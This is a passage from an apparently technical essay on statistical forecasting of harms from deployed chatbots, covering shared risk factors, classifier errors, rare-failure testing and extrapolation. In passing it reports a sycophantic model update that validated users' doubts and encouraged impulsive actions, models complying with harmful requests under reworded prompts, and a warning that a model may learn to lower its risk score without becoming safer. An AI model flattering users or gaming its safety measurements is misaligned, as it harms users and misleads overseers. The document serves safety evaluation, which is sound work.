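| Total harms, λ = 1 | Poisson | Negative binomial, c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.368 | 0.410 |
| 1 | 0.368 | 0.328 |
| 2 | 0.184 | 0.164 |
| 3 | 0.061 | 0.066 |
| 4 or more | 0.019 | 0.033 |

Jensen's inequality also applies to the upper tail, where it implies that uncertainty about Θ can never reduce the expected number of harms above any given limit. This expected excess is a convex function of the Poisson rate. If the rate rises slightly, the expected excess rises in proportion to the probability that the total has already reached the limit, because only then does one more harm add to the excess. That probability increases with the rate. For a limit of 75 harms and an expected count of 60, the expected excess is about 0.10 harms under the Poisson distribution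 and 6.9 under the negative binomial.

Uncertainty about the risks doesn't always raise the probability of exceeding a threshold. The chance of more than 60 harms is 47% under the Poisson distribution but 43% under the negative binomial. The gamma distribution's long right tail puts its median below its mean, so in most years the total is lower than the expected count. The negative binomial gives a higher chance only for thresholds far enough above the mean.

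### Whether the count is still compound Poisson

A mixed Poisson count can also be compound Poisson. A distribution is infinitely divisible if, for every whole number n, it is the distribution of a sum of n independent quantities that all have the same distribution. A compound Poisson total for a year has this property because it is the sum of the totals for n equal periods. *Broadly discrete stable distributions* (2025) states that a count is compound Poisson if it is infinitely divisible into parts that are themselves counts, and that a mixed Poisson count meets this condition whenever the distribution of its rate is infinitely divisible. Gamma, log-normal and Pareto distributions are all infinitely divisible, according to *Biasing with an independent increment* (2025).

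Willmot works out the compound Poisson form of the gamma mixture. With a shape of 4 and λ = 60, the expected number of incidents is 4 ln 16, or about 11.1, and the probability that an incident has exactly y victims is

f_y = (15/16)^y / (y ln 16)

The yearly total has exactly the same distribution whether we expect 60 single-victim harms with an uncertain overall level of risk, or 11.1 incidents averaging 5.4 victims each with no uncertainty about the rate. One year's total therefore can't distinguish the two cases, and neither can many years' totals if Θ takes a new, independent value each year. Distinguishing them requires information about which harms had a common cause.

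The two explanations give different forecasts if the deployment doubles in size. With real incidents, the expected number of incidents doubles to 22.2, their sizes stay the same, and the variance doubles from 960 to 1,920. With a shared factor, the variance rises to 120 + 0.25 × 120² = 3,720. *Discrete Probability Distributions and Statistical Mechanics of Small Systems* (Klebanov and Šumbera, 2026) gives a formula for the negative binomial that explains the difference. The distribution has two parameters, k, which is 4 here, and θ, which is 15/16. Adding independent incidents increases only k, so the variance-to-mean ratio stays at 16. Adding users who share the same Θ increases only θ, so the ratio rises to 31.

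Some shared factors give the count a distribution that is not compound Poisson. Suppose a safeguard holds for the whole year with probability 0.95 and fails with probability 0.05, and that the expected number of harms is 30 if it holds and 630 if it fails. The expected count is then 0.95 × 30 + 0.05 × 630 = 60. The Poisson rate has a variance of 0.95 × 0.05 × 600² = 17,100, so the count has a variance of 17,160 and c is about 2.2.

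*Comments on the infinitely divisibility of the Conway–Maxwell–Poisson distribution* (Markowsky and Patel, 2023) contains an argument about another count distribution that can be adapted to this case. For any number w above 1, the average of w^N is e^(μ(w−1)) when N is a Poisson count with mean μ. The two-state mixture has rates of 30 and 630, so its average of w^N is at most e^(630(w−1)).

Suppose the count were compound Poisson, with a_j expected incidents of size j. The numbers of incidents of different sizes are independent, so the average of w^N would be the product of the terms e^(a_j(w^j − 1)), each of which is at least 1 when w ≥ 1. If incidents of size 2 were possible, the average would be at least e^(a_2(w² − 1)), which exceeds e^(630(w−1)) once w is above 630/a_2. This is a contradiction, and the same reasoning rules out every larger size. With only single-victim incidents left,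 the count would be an ordinary Poisson with a variance of 60, but its variance is 17,160, so it cannot be compound Poisson.

The argument works for any uncertain Θ that has a maximum. Strictly, this includes every realistic shared factor, because no user's risk can exceed 1. This limit doesn't matter in practice for the gamma distribution. In the three-group deployment, Θ would have to exceed 333 before a high-risk user's estimated risk went above 1, which has practically zero probability.

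In the two-state case, the total is either near 30 or near 630. A negative binomial with the same mean and variance gives a 30% chance of no harm and about a 15% chance of between 100 and 500 harms, though both outcomes are practically impossible under the true distribution. Percentiles are also unreliable summaries. The 95th percentile of the total would be 43 harms if the safeguard's failure probability were 4%, but just over 600 if it were 6%.

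### Averaging over the shared factor

The developer can avoid the question of which mixtures are compound Poisson by calculating in two stages:

1. Choose a set of possible values for Θ and give each a probability. The safeguard example needs only two values, 0.5 and 10.5. For a gamma or log-normal factor, a hundred closely spaced values are usually enough.
2. For each value θ, use Panjer's recursion to calculate the compound Poisson distribution with rate νθ, where ν is the expected number of incidents.
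3. Average the resulting distributions, using the probabilities of the values of Θ as weights.

Each run of the recursion takes about 245,000 multiplications to cover all totals up to 700, so even running it for a hundred values of Θ takes little time.

The earlier error bounds still apply because the users are independent once Θ is fixed. If all incidents have the same size distribution, Michel's bound for a given θ is θ times the risk-weighted average risk. Averaging over Θ, whose mean is 1, gives the original bound, so the calculation for the three-group deployment is still accurate to within 0.15 percentage points.

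Ignoring a gamma factor with a c of 0.5 gives a Poisson distribution with a 92% chance of between 48 and 74 harms, while the mixture, which includes it, gives 33%. This error of 59 percentage points is about 400 times the largest error the approximation could cause.

When one incident can harm several people, the variance becomes νE[Y²] + λ²c², where Y is the number of harms in an incident. If 20 incidents are expected and their sizes follow a geometric distribution with a mean of three victims, the first term is 300. A c of 0.5 adds 900, as it does for single-victim harms, for a total of 1,200. The developer should then compare λc² with the variance-to-mean ratio for a fixed rate, which is 5 in this example, rather than with 1.

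### Evidence that users share causes of harm

The size of c is an empirical question, and the mathematics can only show what follows from it. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, study a fleet of AI agents built on one model. The harm from each agent is the sum of an independent part and a common shock, which adds an amount M with probability p and nothing otherwise. They measure risk by expected shortfall, the average harm in a chosen share of the worst outcomes, such as the worst 5%. If p is no larger than that share, s, then as the fleet grows, the expected shortfall of the average harm per agent approaches

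M p/s + μ

where μ is the mean of the independent part. Without a common shock, it falls to μ, which is then the ordinary expected harm.

The safeguard example has the same structure, with M = 600 and μ = 30 harms per 101 million users, and p = 0.05. The average in the worst 5% of years is 600 × 0.05/0.05 + 30 = 630, compared with an overall average of 60. Adding more users of the same system doesn't reduce the worst-year figure.

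The theorem assumes a common shock but provides no evidence that one exists. Nagaraj and Lee describe their numerical parameters as illustrative and call calibration to deployment data the central open problem. Their results also show that connections between agents aren't enough to create a shared factor. If each agent's harm increases by a fixed fraction of the average harm from the others, the expected total rises, but the total in a large fleet remains as predictable as it was without the connections. The total becomes uncertain if that fraction changes with conditions that affect everyone. For example, if agents pass on 20% of the average harm in normal times, the total is multiplied by 1/(1 − 0.2) = 1.25. If they pass on 60% under stress, it is multiplied by 2.5, so the fleet's expected harm doubles even though the agents have no common flaw.

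Experiments provide some evidence that copies of one model fail together. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, ran 18,000 missions in which one AI agent handed its work to another. A fixed program scored the results, so a judging model could not have introduced a correlation. When both agents used the same Mistral model, both failed in 90.0% of the missions in which at least one failed. Using a different model for the second agent significantly reduced the association between the agents' failures in all six comparisons. Choosing that second model from a different company made no significant further difference.

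Different models also make some of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions from one leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with one-third if they had picked at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and more answer choices, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

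Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tested 38 models on ten benchmarks. To estimate how different two models were, they measured how well a compression program could exploit patterns shared by the models' answers to open-ended prompts. Agreement on wrong answers, corrected for chance, averaged 0.167 among the most similar pairs and 0.086 among the least similar, so even the least similar pairs agreed more often than chance would predict.

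These results matter to a developer who hopes to reduce the effect of the shared factor by using several models. Suppose 60 harms are expected in total and each model has a c of 0.5. If everyone used one model, its factor would add 900 to the variance. If users were split equally between two models, the two factors would add 450 if they were independent and 675 if they had a correlation of 0.5. The experiments don't give a value for that correlation, but they make it hard to justify assuming independence.

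All three experiments gave both models the same task or question, which is weaker evidence than seeing harm rise among different users at the same time. Suppose a model always fails on a particular 1% of prompts and never on the rest. Two copies given the same prompt would then either both fail or both succeed. But if each user sends one prompt, chosen independently at random, the number of failures is binomial, with no shared factor. A shared factor arises only if the 1% failure rate is uncertain or changes over time. Users' outcomes would also be dependent if many of them sent the same prompt.

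Changes to deployed systems provide evidence closer to what a developer needs. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and three days later began to withdraw it because it was too eager to please. OpenAI said the model had validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. People with nothing in common except the product received the same change within days of one another. The episode is good evidence of a common cause, but it doesn't show how many people were harmed, if any, or how much anyone's risk rose.

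Mengesha and colleagues estimated a longer-lasting fall during 2025, from about 60% to about 8% undesirable responses in conversations about suicide and self-harm. If harm were proportional to that share, which nobody has established, everyone's risk in such conversations would have fallen more than sevenfold. A forecast that assumed the earlier rate for the following year would have missed by far more than the 8% margin that a Poisson forecast of 60 harms allows.

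For a yearly forecast, Θ reflects the average level of risk over the year, so the duration of a bad change matters as much as its size. An update that made everyone's risk ten times higher for three days would add about 7% to the year's expected count, or 4.4 harms to an expected 60. If the update stayed in place all year, the expected count would be 600.

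## Where the risk estimates come from

A developer cannot observe any user's risk, so it must estimate the risks from usage data, tests and judgement. These estimates can all be wrong together, and by how much depends on the evidence behind each input.

### A chain of three probabilities

Three things usually have to happen before a conversation with a chatbot leads to harm. The user enters a risky situation, such as a conversation about suicide. The model responds badly. The bad response then leads to harm that would not otherwise have occurred. The user's risk is the product of three probabilities:

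p_i = s_i × b_i × h_i

Here s_i is the probability that user i enters the situation during the period, b_i is the probability of a bad response in that situation, and h_i is the probability that harm follows from a bad response. If these are 1 in 100, 1 in 50 and 1 in 1,000, the user's risk is 1 in 5 million. If a user enters several risky situations, the risks combine in the same way as the risks of separate messages.

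Each probability applies only to people who have reached that step, and ignoring this can cause large errors. For example, suppose 1,000 users enter a risky situation, 100 of them in long conversations and 900 in short ones. In the long conversations, the model responds badly 11% of the time, and 1% of bad responses lead to harm. In the short ones, it responds badly 1% of the time, and 0.1% of bad responses lead to harm. Averaged over all 1,000 users, the probability of a bad response (b) is 2% and the probability that a bad response leads to harm (h) is 0.19%, which implies 0.038 expected harms. The correct figure is 0.119, about three times as high, because most bad responses occur in the long conversations, where they are also more likely to lead to harm. The developer needs the average of h over bad responses, which is about 0.6%.

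The evidence gets weaker along the chain.

| Link | What developers can measure | What they must assume |
|---|---|---|
| User enters a risky situation | Share of real conversations that a classifier flags | The classifier's error rates |
| Model responds badly | Failures in tests and in samples of real traffic | Rates too low to show up in tests, and how closely tests resemble use |
| Harm follows | Little, from conversation logs alone | Most of the probability |

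### How many users enter a risky situation

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) is one of the few public sources on how many users show signs of a mental health crisis. It estimates that around 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and that around 0.07% show possible signs of mental health emergencies related to psychosis or mania. Some users belong to both groups, so adding the two figures would count them twice.

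These are weekly figures, but a yearly forecast needs the share of users who enter the situation at least once in the year. For a fixed group of people who use ChatGPT every week, the weekly figure alone is consistent with a yearly share anywhere from 0.15%, if the same people have such conversations each week, to 7.8%, if different people have them each week.

The figures also describe what people write, which is only a proxy for the danger they are in. Someone may be at high risk and never mention it, while others who mention it may not be in immediate danger.

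OpenAI warns that because these conversations are so rare, small differences in measurement can significantly affect the reported numbers. It says the estimates may change materially as its definitions and methods improve. One reason is the trade-off between recall, the share of relevant conversations that a classifier finds, and precision, the share of flagged conversations that are relevant. OpenAI accepts some false positives to get useful recall, and compares the problem to testing for a rare disease.

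### How false positives swamp a rare category

Consider an invented category that contains 1 in 1,000 users. A classifier finds 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.5% of everyone else.

| | Users | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| In the category | 1,000 | 900 |
| Not in the category | 999,000 | 4,995 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 5,895 |

Only 15% of the flagged users belong to the category, and the flagged share, 0.59%, is almost six times the true share. If the developer knows both error rates, it can correct for them:

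true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

This gives (0.005895 − 0.005)/(0.9 − 0.005) = 0.001, or 0.1%, which is the true value. But the correction is very sensitive to errors in the false-positive rate. If the real false-positive rate is 0.6% and the developer still uses 0.5%, the estimate is 0.21%, about twice the true value. If the real false-positive rate is 0.4%, the estimate is slightly below zero.

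Measuring the false-positive rate accurately enough takes a lot of labelling. Even with 20,000 labelled conversations from users outside the category, the standard error would be about 0.05 percentage points, half the share that the developer wants to estimate. Reviewers could instead check a sample of the flagged users, which would measure precision directly but would not show how many people in the category the classifier missed.

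An error of this kind affects the estimate for every user, so it belongs in the shared factor. For example, if the category is half as common as the developer thinks, s is twice as high as it should be.

### Scores on deliberately hard tests

For the second link, published test scores may overstate how often a model responds badly in ordinary use. In OpenAI's test of more than 1,000 challenging conversations about self-harm and suicide, an automated grader scored the new GPT-5 model as 91% compliant with the desired behaviour. The remaining 9% is not the failure rate for ordinary conversations on the subject, because OpenAI chose examples that were likely to produce bad responses. OpenAI says that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic".

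Even the relative improvement on such tests may not carry over to real use. On the self-harm test, non-compliance fell by 61%, from 23% to 9%, and OpenAI estimates a similar reduction of 65% in production. On the test for psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms, non-compliance fell by 89%, from 73% to 8%, but the estimated reduction in production was only 65%.

The grading is uncertain too. Clinicians who judged the same responses agreed 71–77% of the time. A developer that counts "bad responses" therefore has to decide whose judgement to use, and that choice changes b for every user.

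### When testing finds no failures

Tests often produce no failures at all. If a model fails each test independently with probability q, the probability of no failures in m tests is (1 − q)^m. The 95% upper bound is the value of q that makes this probability 0.05:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/m) ≈ −ln(0.05)/m ≈ 3/m

A thousand tests without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 0.3%, at the 95% confidence level. If the deployment will contain 10 million similar situations, the model could still respond badly 30,000 times. To limit the expected number of bad responses to one, the developer would need 30 million tests without a failure. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes more generally that events never observed in development are likely to become prominent in deployment.

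The value 3/m is an upper bound on the failure rate, not an estimate of it. A developer that treats it as the known rate would calculate an expected 30,000 bad responses, with a Poisson range of about 29,700 to 30,300. But the tests are also consistent with no bad responses at all.

An estimate needs observed failures, and rare failures take many tests to observe. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) notes that the number of labelled runs needed for a fixed relative precision is inversely proportional to the failure rate. Seeing about ten failures takes 1,000 tests if the rate is 1 in 100 and 10 million if it is 1 in a million.

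### Forecasts from near-failures

Jones and colleagues get more information from each test by measuring how close it came to failure. They define a query's elicitation probability as the probability that a randomly sampled response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A query that produces a safe response every time in a small test may still have an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000.

Jones and colleagues use the term "aggregate risk" for the probability of at least one bad output when the model answers each query in a deployment once. It can be calculated from the elicitation probabilities with the same product formula that turns message risks into a per-user risk. If each of 500,000 queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a bad output, the aggregate risk is over 99%.

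A small test probably won't include the few queries that account for much of the risk, so Jones and colleagues extrapolate. They convert each elicitation probability e to a score, −log(−log e), and take the ten highest scores in the test. They fit a straight line relating these scores to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. Extending the line gives the score that one query in 100,000 should reach, even if the test had only 1,000 queries.

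For example, suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10^(−6), and one in 1,000 has at least 10^(−4). The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If the trend is a straight line on this scale, the exponent shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in rarity, to 2.67 and then 1.78. The line therefore forecasts a probability of at least 0.002 for one query in 10,000 and at least 0.017 for one in 100,000.

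With these numbers, a deployment of 100,000 queries would produce about 0.13 bad outputs on average. About nine-tenths of that total comes from queries beyond the top 0.1%, where the test has essentially no data, so the forecast depends almost entirely on whether the line stays straight there.

Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for information about ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. For most of the experiments, they measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, which they could calculate without repeated sampling. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all test and deployment sizes, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten and 34% were underestimates. A simpler method, which fitted a log-normal distribution to all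 the elicitation probabilities, underestimated 72% of the time. Jones and colleagues regard underestimates as more dangerous than overestimates because underestimates give developers a false sense of security.

The typical error was still large, a factor of about 50 when averaged on a logarithmic scale. In a smaller and more realistic experiment, which sampled whole responses and checked them for key information, the factor was only about 1.5. But that problem was easier, since the highest probability seen in testing was already within a factor of about three of the highest in deployment.

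### Why extrapolation can miss the worst inputs

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) describes three sources of error in this method. Noise in the highest test scores makes the forecast slightly too high on average when the line uses ten scores. The real tail may also curve away from the line in either direction. Finally, when deployment contains a rare kind of input that the test lacks, the forecast is too low.

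In their example, one prompt in 100 million makes a model likely to comply with a request it should refuse. A test with a million prompts would probably contain no such prompt, while a deployment with ten billion would contain about a hundred. If ordinary prompts carry little information about these rare ones, no method that uses only ordinary prompts can predict the effect of the rare ones.

Schwarzer and Niekum also tried the method on real user prompts marked as toxic, measuring harm as the probability that a model's response begins with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. The measure is narrow, but the result is a reason not to treat the 34% underestimation rate as typical.

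Their remedy is to change the model so that its failures are easier to forecast. They repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small test set and a large simulated deployment, and train the model to reduce the error in forecasting the deployment from the test set. In one experiment, a language model had to keep a password secret, and in the other, an agent had to cross a grid without stepping on traps. Both experiments were designed so that the test set usually lacked the dangerous inputs. Training cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 in the password experiment and 14 in the grid experiment.

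The method needs examples of the rare inputs during training. Schwarzer and Niekum trained language models of at most 8 billion parameters, and they warn that a model may learn to lower its risk score without becoming safer. To check for this, they sampled 8,064 longer responses from each version of a password-keeping model. The original version leaked the password in 388 responses, and the trained version never leaked it. The trained version's leak rate on those prompts could still be almost 4 in 10,000, according to the zero-failure bound.

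### Cheaper ways to measure rare failures

In other work from 2026, Angell and colleagues try to measure small probabilities with fewer samples by using importance sampling. They draw responses from a deliberately unsafe version of the model, then weight each response to correct for the difference between the two versions. If a harmful response has a probability of 0.5 under the unsafe version and 0.0005 under the real one, each occurrence counts as 0.001 of a failure. The method matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

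Angell and colleagues also show that a single response can be misleading. Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model, gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when asked once for its most likely answer. With 10,000 random samples per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. Small changes in wording also mattered. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the worst of 25 rewordings raised another model's probability of a harmful answer from about 1 in a million to 19%. Even a precise failure rate for one prompt may therefore be a poor estimate of the risk when the next user asks the same thing in different words.

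Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample from the original model without building an unsafe version of it. They periodically shift effort towards partly written responses that seem more likely to end in failure, judging by the model's internal activity. *ALE* makes the failure more common by partly undoing the effect of fine-tuning. It measures the failure rate under those conditions, then extrapolates back to the model of interest along a straight line on a logarithmic scale.

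These methods can also have systematic errors. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) finds that treating transformed internal activations as independent when they are only uncorrelated mainly leads to overestimates for rare events. It argues that comparisons between methods should reflect the consequences of both kinds of error, since underestimates miss real failures and overestimates waste auditing effort.

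### From a failure rate to an expected count

Once the developer has a failure rate, they usually multiply it by the expected number of uses. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) does this with repeated answers to 90 prompts about safety and security. Two models, Gemma 3N E4B and GPT-OSS-20B, scored similarly (0.978 and 0.989) when each answered every prompt three times. With 100 answers per prompt, their failure rates were clearly different.

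| Expected failures per 100,000 queries | Gemma 3N E4B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers only | 5,361 | 1,262 |
| Also counting failures to refuse clearly | 19,504 | 1,715 |
| Also counting incoherent answers | 19,504 | 7,821 |

The definition of failure changes the result for either model by a factor of three to six. The figures also apply only to prompts like those in the test. Most of those prompts would be unusual in ordinary traffic, so multiplying the figures by a chatbot's total number of queries would make no sense.

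Broadwater says that the multiplication assumes independent responses. But as with harms, the mean is the same whether or not the responses are independent. Dependence changes only the spread, which the multiplication doesn't calculate.

### An estimate based on k failures

The spread also depends on how well the tests determined the failure rate. Let q be the true rate. The number of failures in m tests, K, is approximately Poisson with mean mq. The developer expects n similar situations in deployment and forecasts nK/m bad responses. The actual number, N, has mean nq, and we assume for now that it is Poisson when q is fixed.

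The forecast error is N − nK/m. Since the tests and the deployment are independent, their variances add:

nq + (n/m)² × mq = nq(1 + n/m)

If the tests produced k failures, the forecast is λ = nk/m, so n/m equals λ/k. The variance-to-mean ratio of the forecast is therefore about

1 + λ/k

The same result holds for harms if each bad response leads to harm with a known probability, because this scales λ down and leaves k unchanged. The result also agrees with the formula for a shared factor, 1 + λc², with c = 1/√k. Everyone's estimate uses the same k failures, so if the tests happened to produce too few failures, all the estimates are too low.

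A gamma distribution with shape k is a natural choice for this shared factor. The previous section's distribution, with shape 4 and c = 0.5, therefore corresponds to an estimate based on just four failures. With 60 expected harms, the range depends on k as follows.

| Failures seen in testing, k | Variance-to-mean ratio | Standard deviation | About 95% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 60 | 1 to 223 |
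| 4 | 16 | 31 | 15 to 134 |
| 10 | 7 | 20 | 26 to 106 |
| 60 | 2 | 11 | 40 to 83 |
| 600 | 1.1 | 8.1 | 45 to 76 |
| Rate known exactly | 1 | 7.7 | 45 to 75 |

A Poisson range is credible only if testing produced far more failures (k) than the harms expected in deployment (λ). To keep the variance within 10% of the Poisson value, k must be at least ten times λ.

Whether this is feasible depends on how often bad responses lead to harm. If 1 in 1,000 does, then 60 expected harms imply 60,000 bad responses in deployment, and the developer could see 600 of them by testing 1% as many situations as will occur in deployment. If every bad response causes harm, 60 expected harms imply only 60 bad responses, and the developer would need to test ten times as many situations as will occur in deployment to see 600.

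If testing finds no failures, the formula doesn't work, and the forecast depends on what the developer believed before testing. If the developer considered all failure rates equally likely, then m tests without a failure give an average rate of about 1/m and a variance-to-mean ratio of 1 + λ. For 10,000 tests and a million situations, the forecast is 100 bad responses, with a 95% upper limit of about 300. A developer with good reason to expect a much lower rate would get a lower forecast from the same tests, and nobody could tell from those tests which forecast was right.

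### What counts as an observed failure

The formula assumes that the k failures are independent, but failures in repeated answers to the same prompt may not be. Gemma's rate of harmful answers in Broadwater's test corresponds to about 482 failures in 9,000 answers. If these failures were spread evenly over the 90 prompts, the relative error would be about 5%. But if roughly five prompts had failed every time and the rest never, the test would provide little more information about new prompts than five independent failures would, and the relative error would be about 45%.

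For methods that don't count failures directly, the developer can use an equivalent k, defined as 1/c², where c is the relative standard error of the estimate. If ordinary sampling finds ten failures in 10,000 responses, the 95% interval is about 4.8 to 18 failures per 10,000. (Angell and colleagues use this example, but print the upper end ten times too low.) An importance-sampling estimate with an equally wide interval has an equivalent k of about ten, however many harmful responses the unsafe version produced.

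By this measure, tail extrapolation provides little evidence. If forecast errors were log-normal and centred on the truth, 86% of them falling within a factor of ten would imply a c of about 3.2, equivalent to the evidence from a tenth of a failure. The comparison is rough because the 86% figure concerns the single worst query, not the average failure rate. Still, it suggests that a forecast can help spot a serious risk in advance but be far too imprecise to justify a Poisson range.

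### The link with the least evidence

The errors in s, b and h all affect the shared factor. If they are independent, and the evidence for the three links is worth k_s, k_b and k_h observed events, then

1 + c² = (1 + 1/k_s)(1 + 1/k_b)(1 + 1/k_h)

When all three are large, c² is approximately 1/k_s + 1/k_b + 1/k_h, so the link with the smallest k largely determines the result.

This will often be the third link. OpenAI's post reports on conversations and responses, but not on what happened to users afterwards. For 2025, Mengesha and colleagues give figures of about 4 million bad conversations and four harms found in news reports. These would imply an h of 1 in a million if the press had covered every harm, but it surely did not, and nobody knows how many cases it missed.

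A direct study of outcomes would have to separate the harm that bad responses caused from the harm that would have happened anyway. Suppose a study follows 10,000 people who received bad responses and 10,000 similar people who received good ones. If 30 people in the first group and 20 in the second come to harm, the estimated effect is 10 harms. If the counts are Poisson, the variance of their difference is about 30 + 20 = 50, so the standard deviation is about 7. The relative error is then about 0.7, so these 50 observed harms count as only about two in the formula.

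Suppose the developer also has 10,000 confirmed cases for the first link and 600 bad responses for the second. For 60 expected harms, the variance-to-mean ratio would be about 31. Doubling the number of bad responses seen in testing would barely change the ratio, but an outcome study ten times as large would reduce it to about 4.

### When tests differ from deployment

So far the tests have had the same failure rate as the deployment. If deployment has a different rate, the developer needs another factor for the ratio between the two. Let c_d be that factor's relative standard deviation. An estimate based on k failures then has

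c² = (1 + 1/k)(1 + c_d²) − 1

As the number of failures k grows, c² approaches c_d² rather than zero. If c_d is 0.5, then c is 0.61 with ten failures, 0.501 with a thousand and 0.5 with unlimited testing. With the same c_d and 60 expected harms, the variance-to-mean ratio never falls below 16, however much testing is done.

Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, but they note that real adversaries may adapt their queries to the model and that people may find new uses for it. Schwarzer and Niekum measured the effect of one mismatch between test and deployment queries. When the test sets for their password experiment contained only the mildest kind of attack, the squared forecast error rose from 3.1 to 13.8. Schwarzer and Niekum also prove that, if the deployment is large enough, two distributions of risk scores can be very similar by standard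 measures and still differ by any amount in their highest scores.

One remedy is to test on real conversations. OpenAI's *Deployment Simulation* replays past conversations with a new model and counts how often it misbehaves. OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million de-identified conversations and tracked 20 categories of undesired behaviour. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*, the researchers fixed their predictions for GPT-5.4 before looking at any of its real usage data, so they could not adjust the forecast to fit the result.

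*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that, for categories whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time. In 8 of 11 such comparisons, it was more accurate than assuming that the previous model's rate would continue. Models were about as likely to suspect a test in the simulation as in real use, which removes another difference between tests and deployment.

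This is better evidence for the second link than a set of hard prompts, but predicting the direction of a change is much easier than predicting a rate to within a few per cent. The conversations also come only from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and these users may differ from the rest. There are too few conversations to measure very rare behaviours. Even if one model had answered all 1.3 million without showing a behaviour, its rate could still be above 2 in a million. Few people outside OpenAI can check the results because, as the company acknowledges, outside evaluators generally cannot access private conversations.

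## A worked forecast and what safety thresholds take from it

Once a developer has estimated the users' risks and judged how far the estimates could all be too high or all be too low, the rest of the forecast is calculation. This example changes the three-group deployment so that incidents have several victims. Each user is a third as likely as before to cause an incident, but an incident harms three people on average, so the developer still expects 60 harms a year.

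### The procedure step by step

1. Define the harm and the period, and put users with similar risks in the same group. For each group, enter the number of users and their mean risk. In the example, the developer expects 3.3 incidents a year from the low-risk group, 6.7 from the middle group and 10 from the high-risk group, or 20 in total.
2. Calculate the risk-weighted average risk. Here it is about 0.0005, so a Poisson distribution for the number of incidents is accurate to within 0.05 percentage points. If the average is too high for the accuracy required, count the users with the highest risks exactly and recalculate it for the rest.
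3. Choose a distribution for incident sizes. The example uses a geometric distribution with a mean of 3. If the groups cause incidents of different sizes, weight each group's distribution by its expected number of incidents.
4. Choose a distribution for the shared factor, Θ, with a spread that reflects the evidence. The example uses a gamma distribution with a c of 0.5, which suits estimates based on about four observed failures. Replace it with about a hundred closely spaced values, each with its own probability.
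5. For each value θ, multiply the expected number of incidents by θ and calculate the distribution of the total with Panjer's recursion. Multiply the risks of any users counted exactly by θ as well, and combine their count with the rest.
6. Average these distributions, using the probabilities from step 4 as weights.
7. Calculate the quantities that the decision depends on, then repeat the calculation with other plausible choices in steps 3 and 4.

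Step 5 can produce risks above 1. In the variant with single-victim harms, 100 users have an estimated risk of 0.3 each. If a safeguard failure would make everyone's risk 10.5 times the estimate, theirs would be 3.15, which isn't a probability. Capping their risk at 1 limits the group to at most 100 harms and lowers the expected harms in a year with a failed safeguard from 630 to 415. With a 5% chance of failure, the overall expected count falls from 60 to about 49. The risk estimates and the shared factor are inconsistent here, so the developer has to revise one of them.

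Exact counting also matters less once the model includes a shared factor. In the same variant, it lowers the variance by 15% (from 60 to 51) if the risks are known, but by only about 1% (from 960 to about 949) with the gamma factor.

Simulation is simpler than the recursion when parts of the model affect one another. For example, a safeguard might fail partway through the year, incidents might be larger after it fails, or the groups might have separate but correlated factors. For each simulated year, the developer draws the shared factor, then the number of incidents, then a size for each incident, and adds up the harms. The share of simulated years with more than 100 harms estimates the probability of that outcome.

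With 10,000 simulated years, the standard error for a probability of 10% is 0.3 percentage points. Estimating a probability of one in a million with a relative error of 10% would take about 100 million simulated years. The developer can avoid much of this work by drawing only the uncertain factors at random and calculating the remaining probabilities exactly.

### Forecasts with the same mean

In the first three forecasts below, each incident harms one person. They assume, in order, known risks, a gamma factor with a c of 0.5, and a safeguard with a 5% chance of failing for the whole year. The last two have 20 expected incidents with a mean of 3 victims each, and the bottom row is the worked example.

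| Forecast with 60 expected harms | Variance | No harm | More than 100 | More than 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson | 60 | 1 in 10^26 | 1 in a million | Practically zero |
| Gamma factor | 960 | 1 in 66,000 | 10% | 1 in 20 billion |
| Two-state safeguard | 17,160 | 1 in 10^13 | 5% | 5% |
| Clusters, known risks | 300 | 1 in 500 million | 1.8% | Practically zero |
| Clusters and gamma factor | 1,200 | 1 in 1,300 | 12% | 1 in a billion |

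Under the gamma factor, nearly all of the 10% chance of more than 100 harms comes from uncertainty about the risks. The total exceeds 100 with probability 10.4%, and the true expected count exceeds 100 with probability 10.1%. The chance of more than 100 harms is therefore close to the chance that the true risks are at least 1.7 times the estimates.

The two-state safeguard has by far the largest variance, but it is only half as likely as the gamma factor to produce more than 100 harms. It is far more likely to produce more than 500, so a single threshold is not enough to rank the two forecasts.

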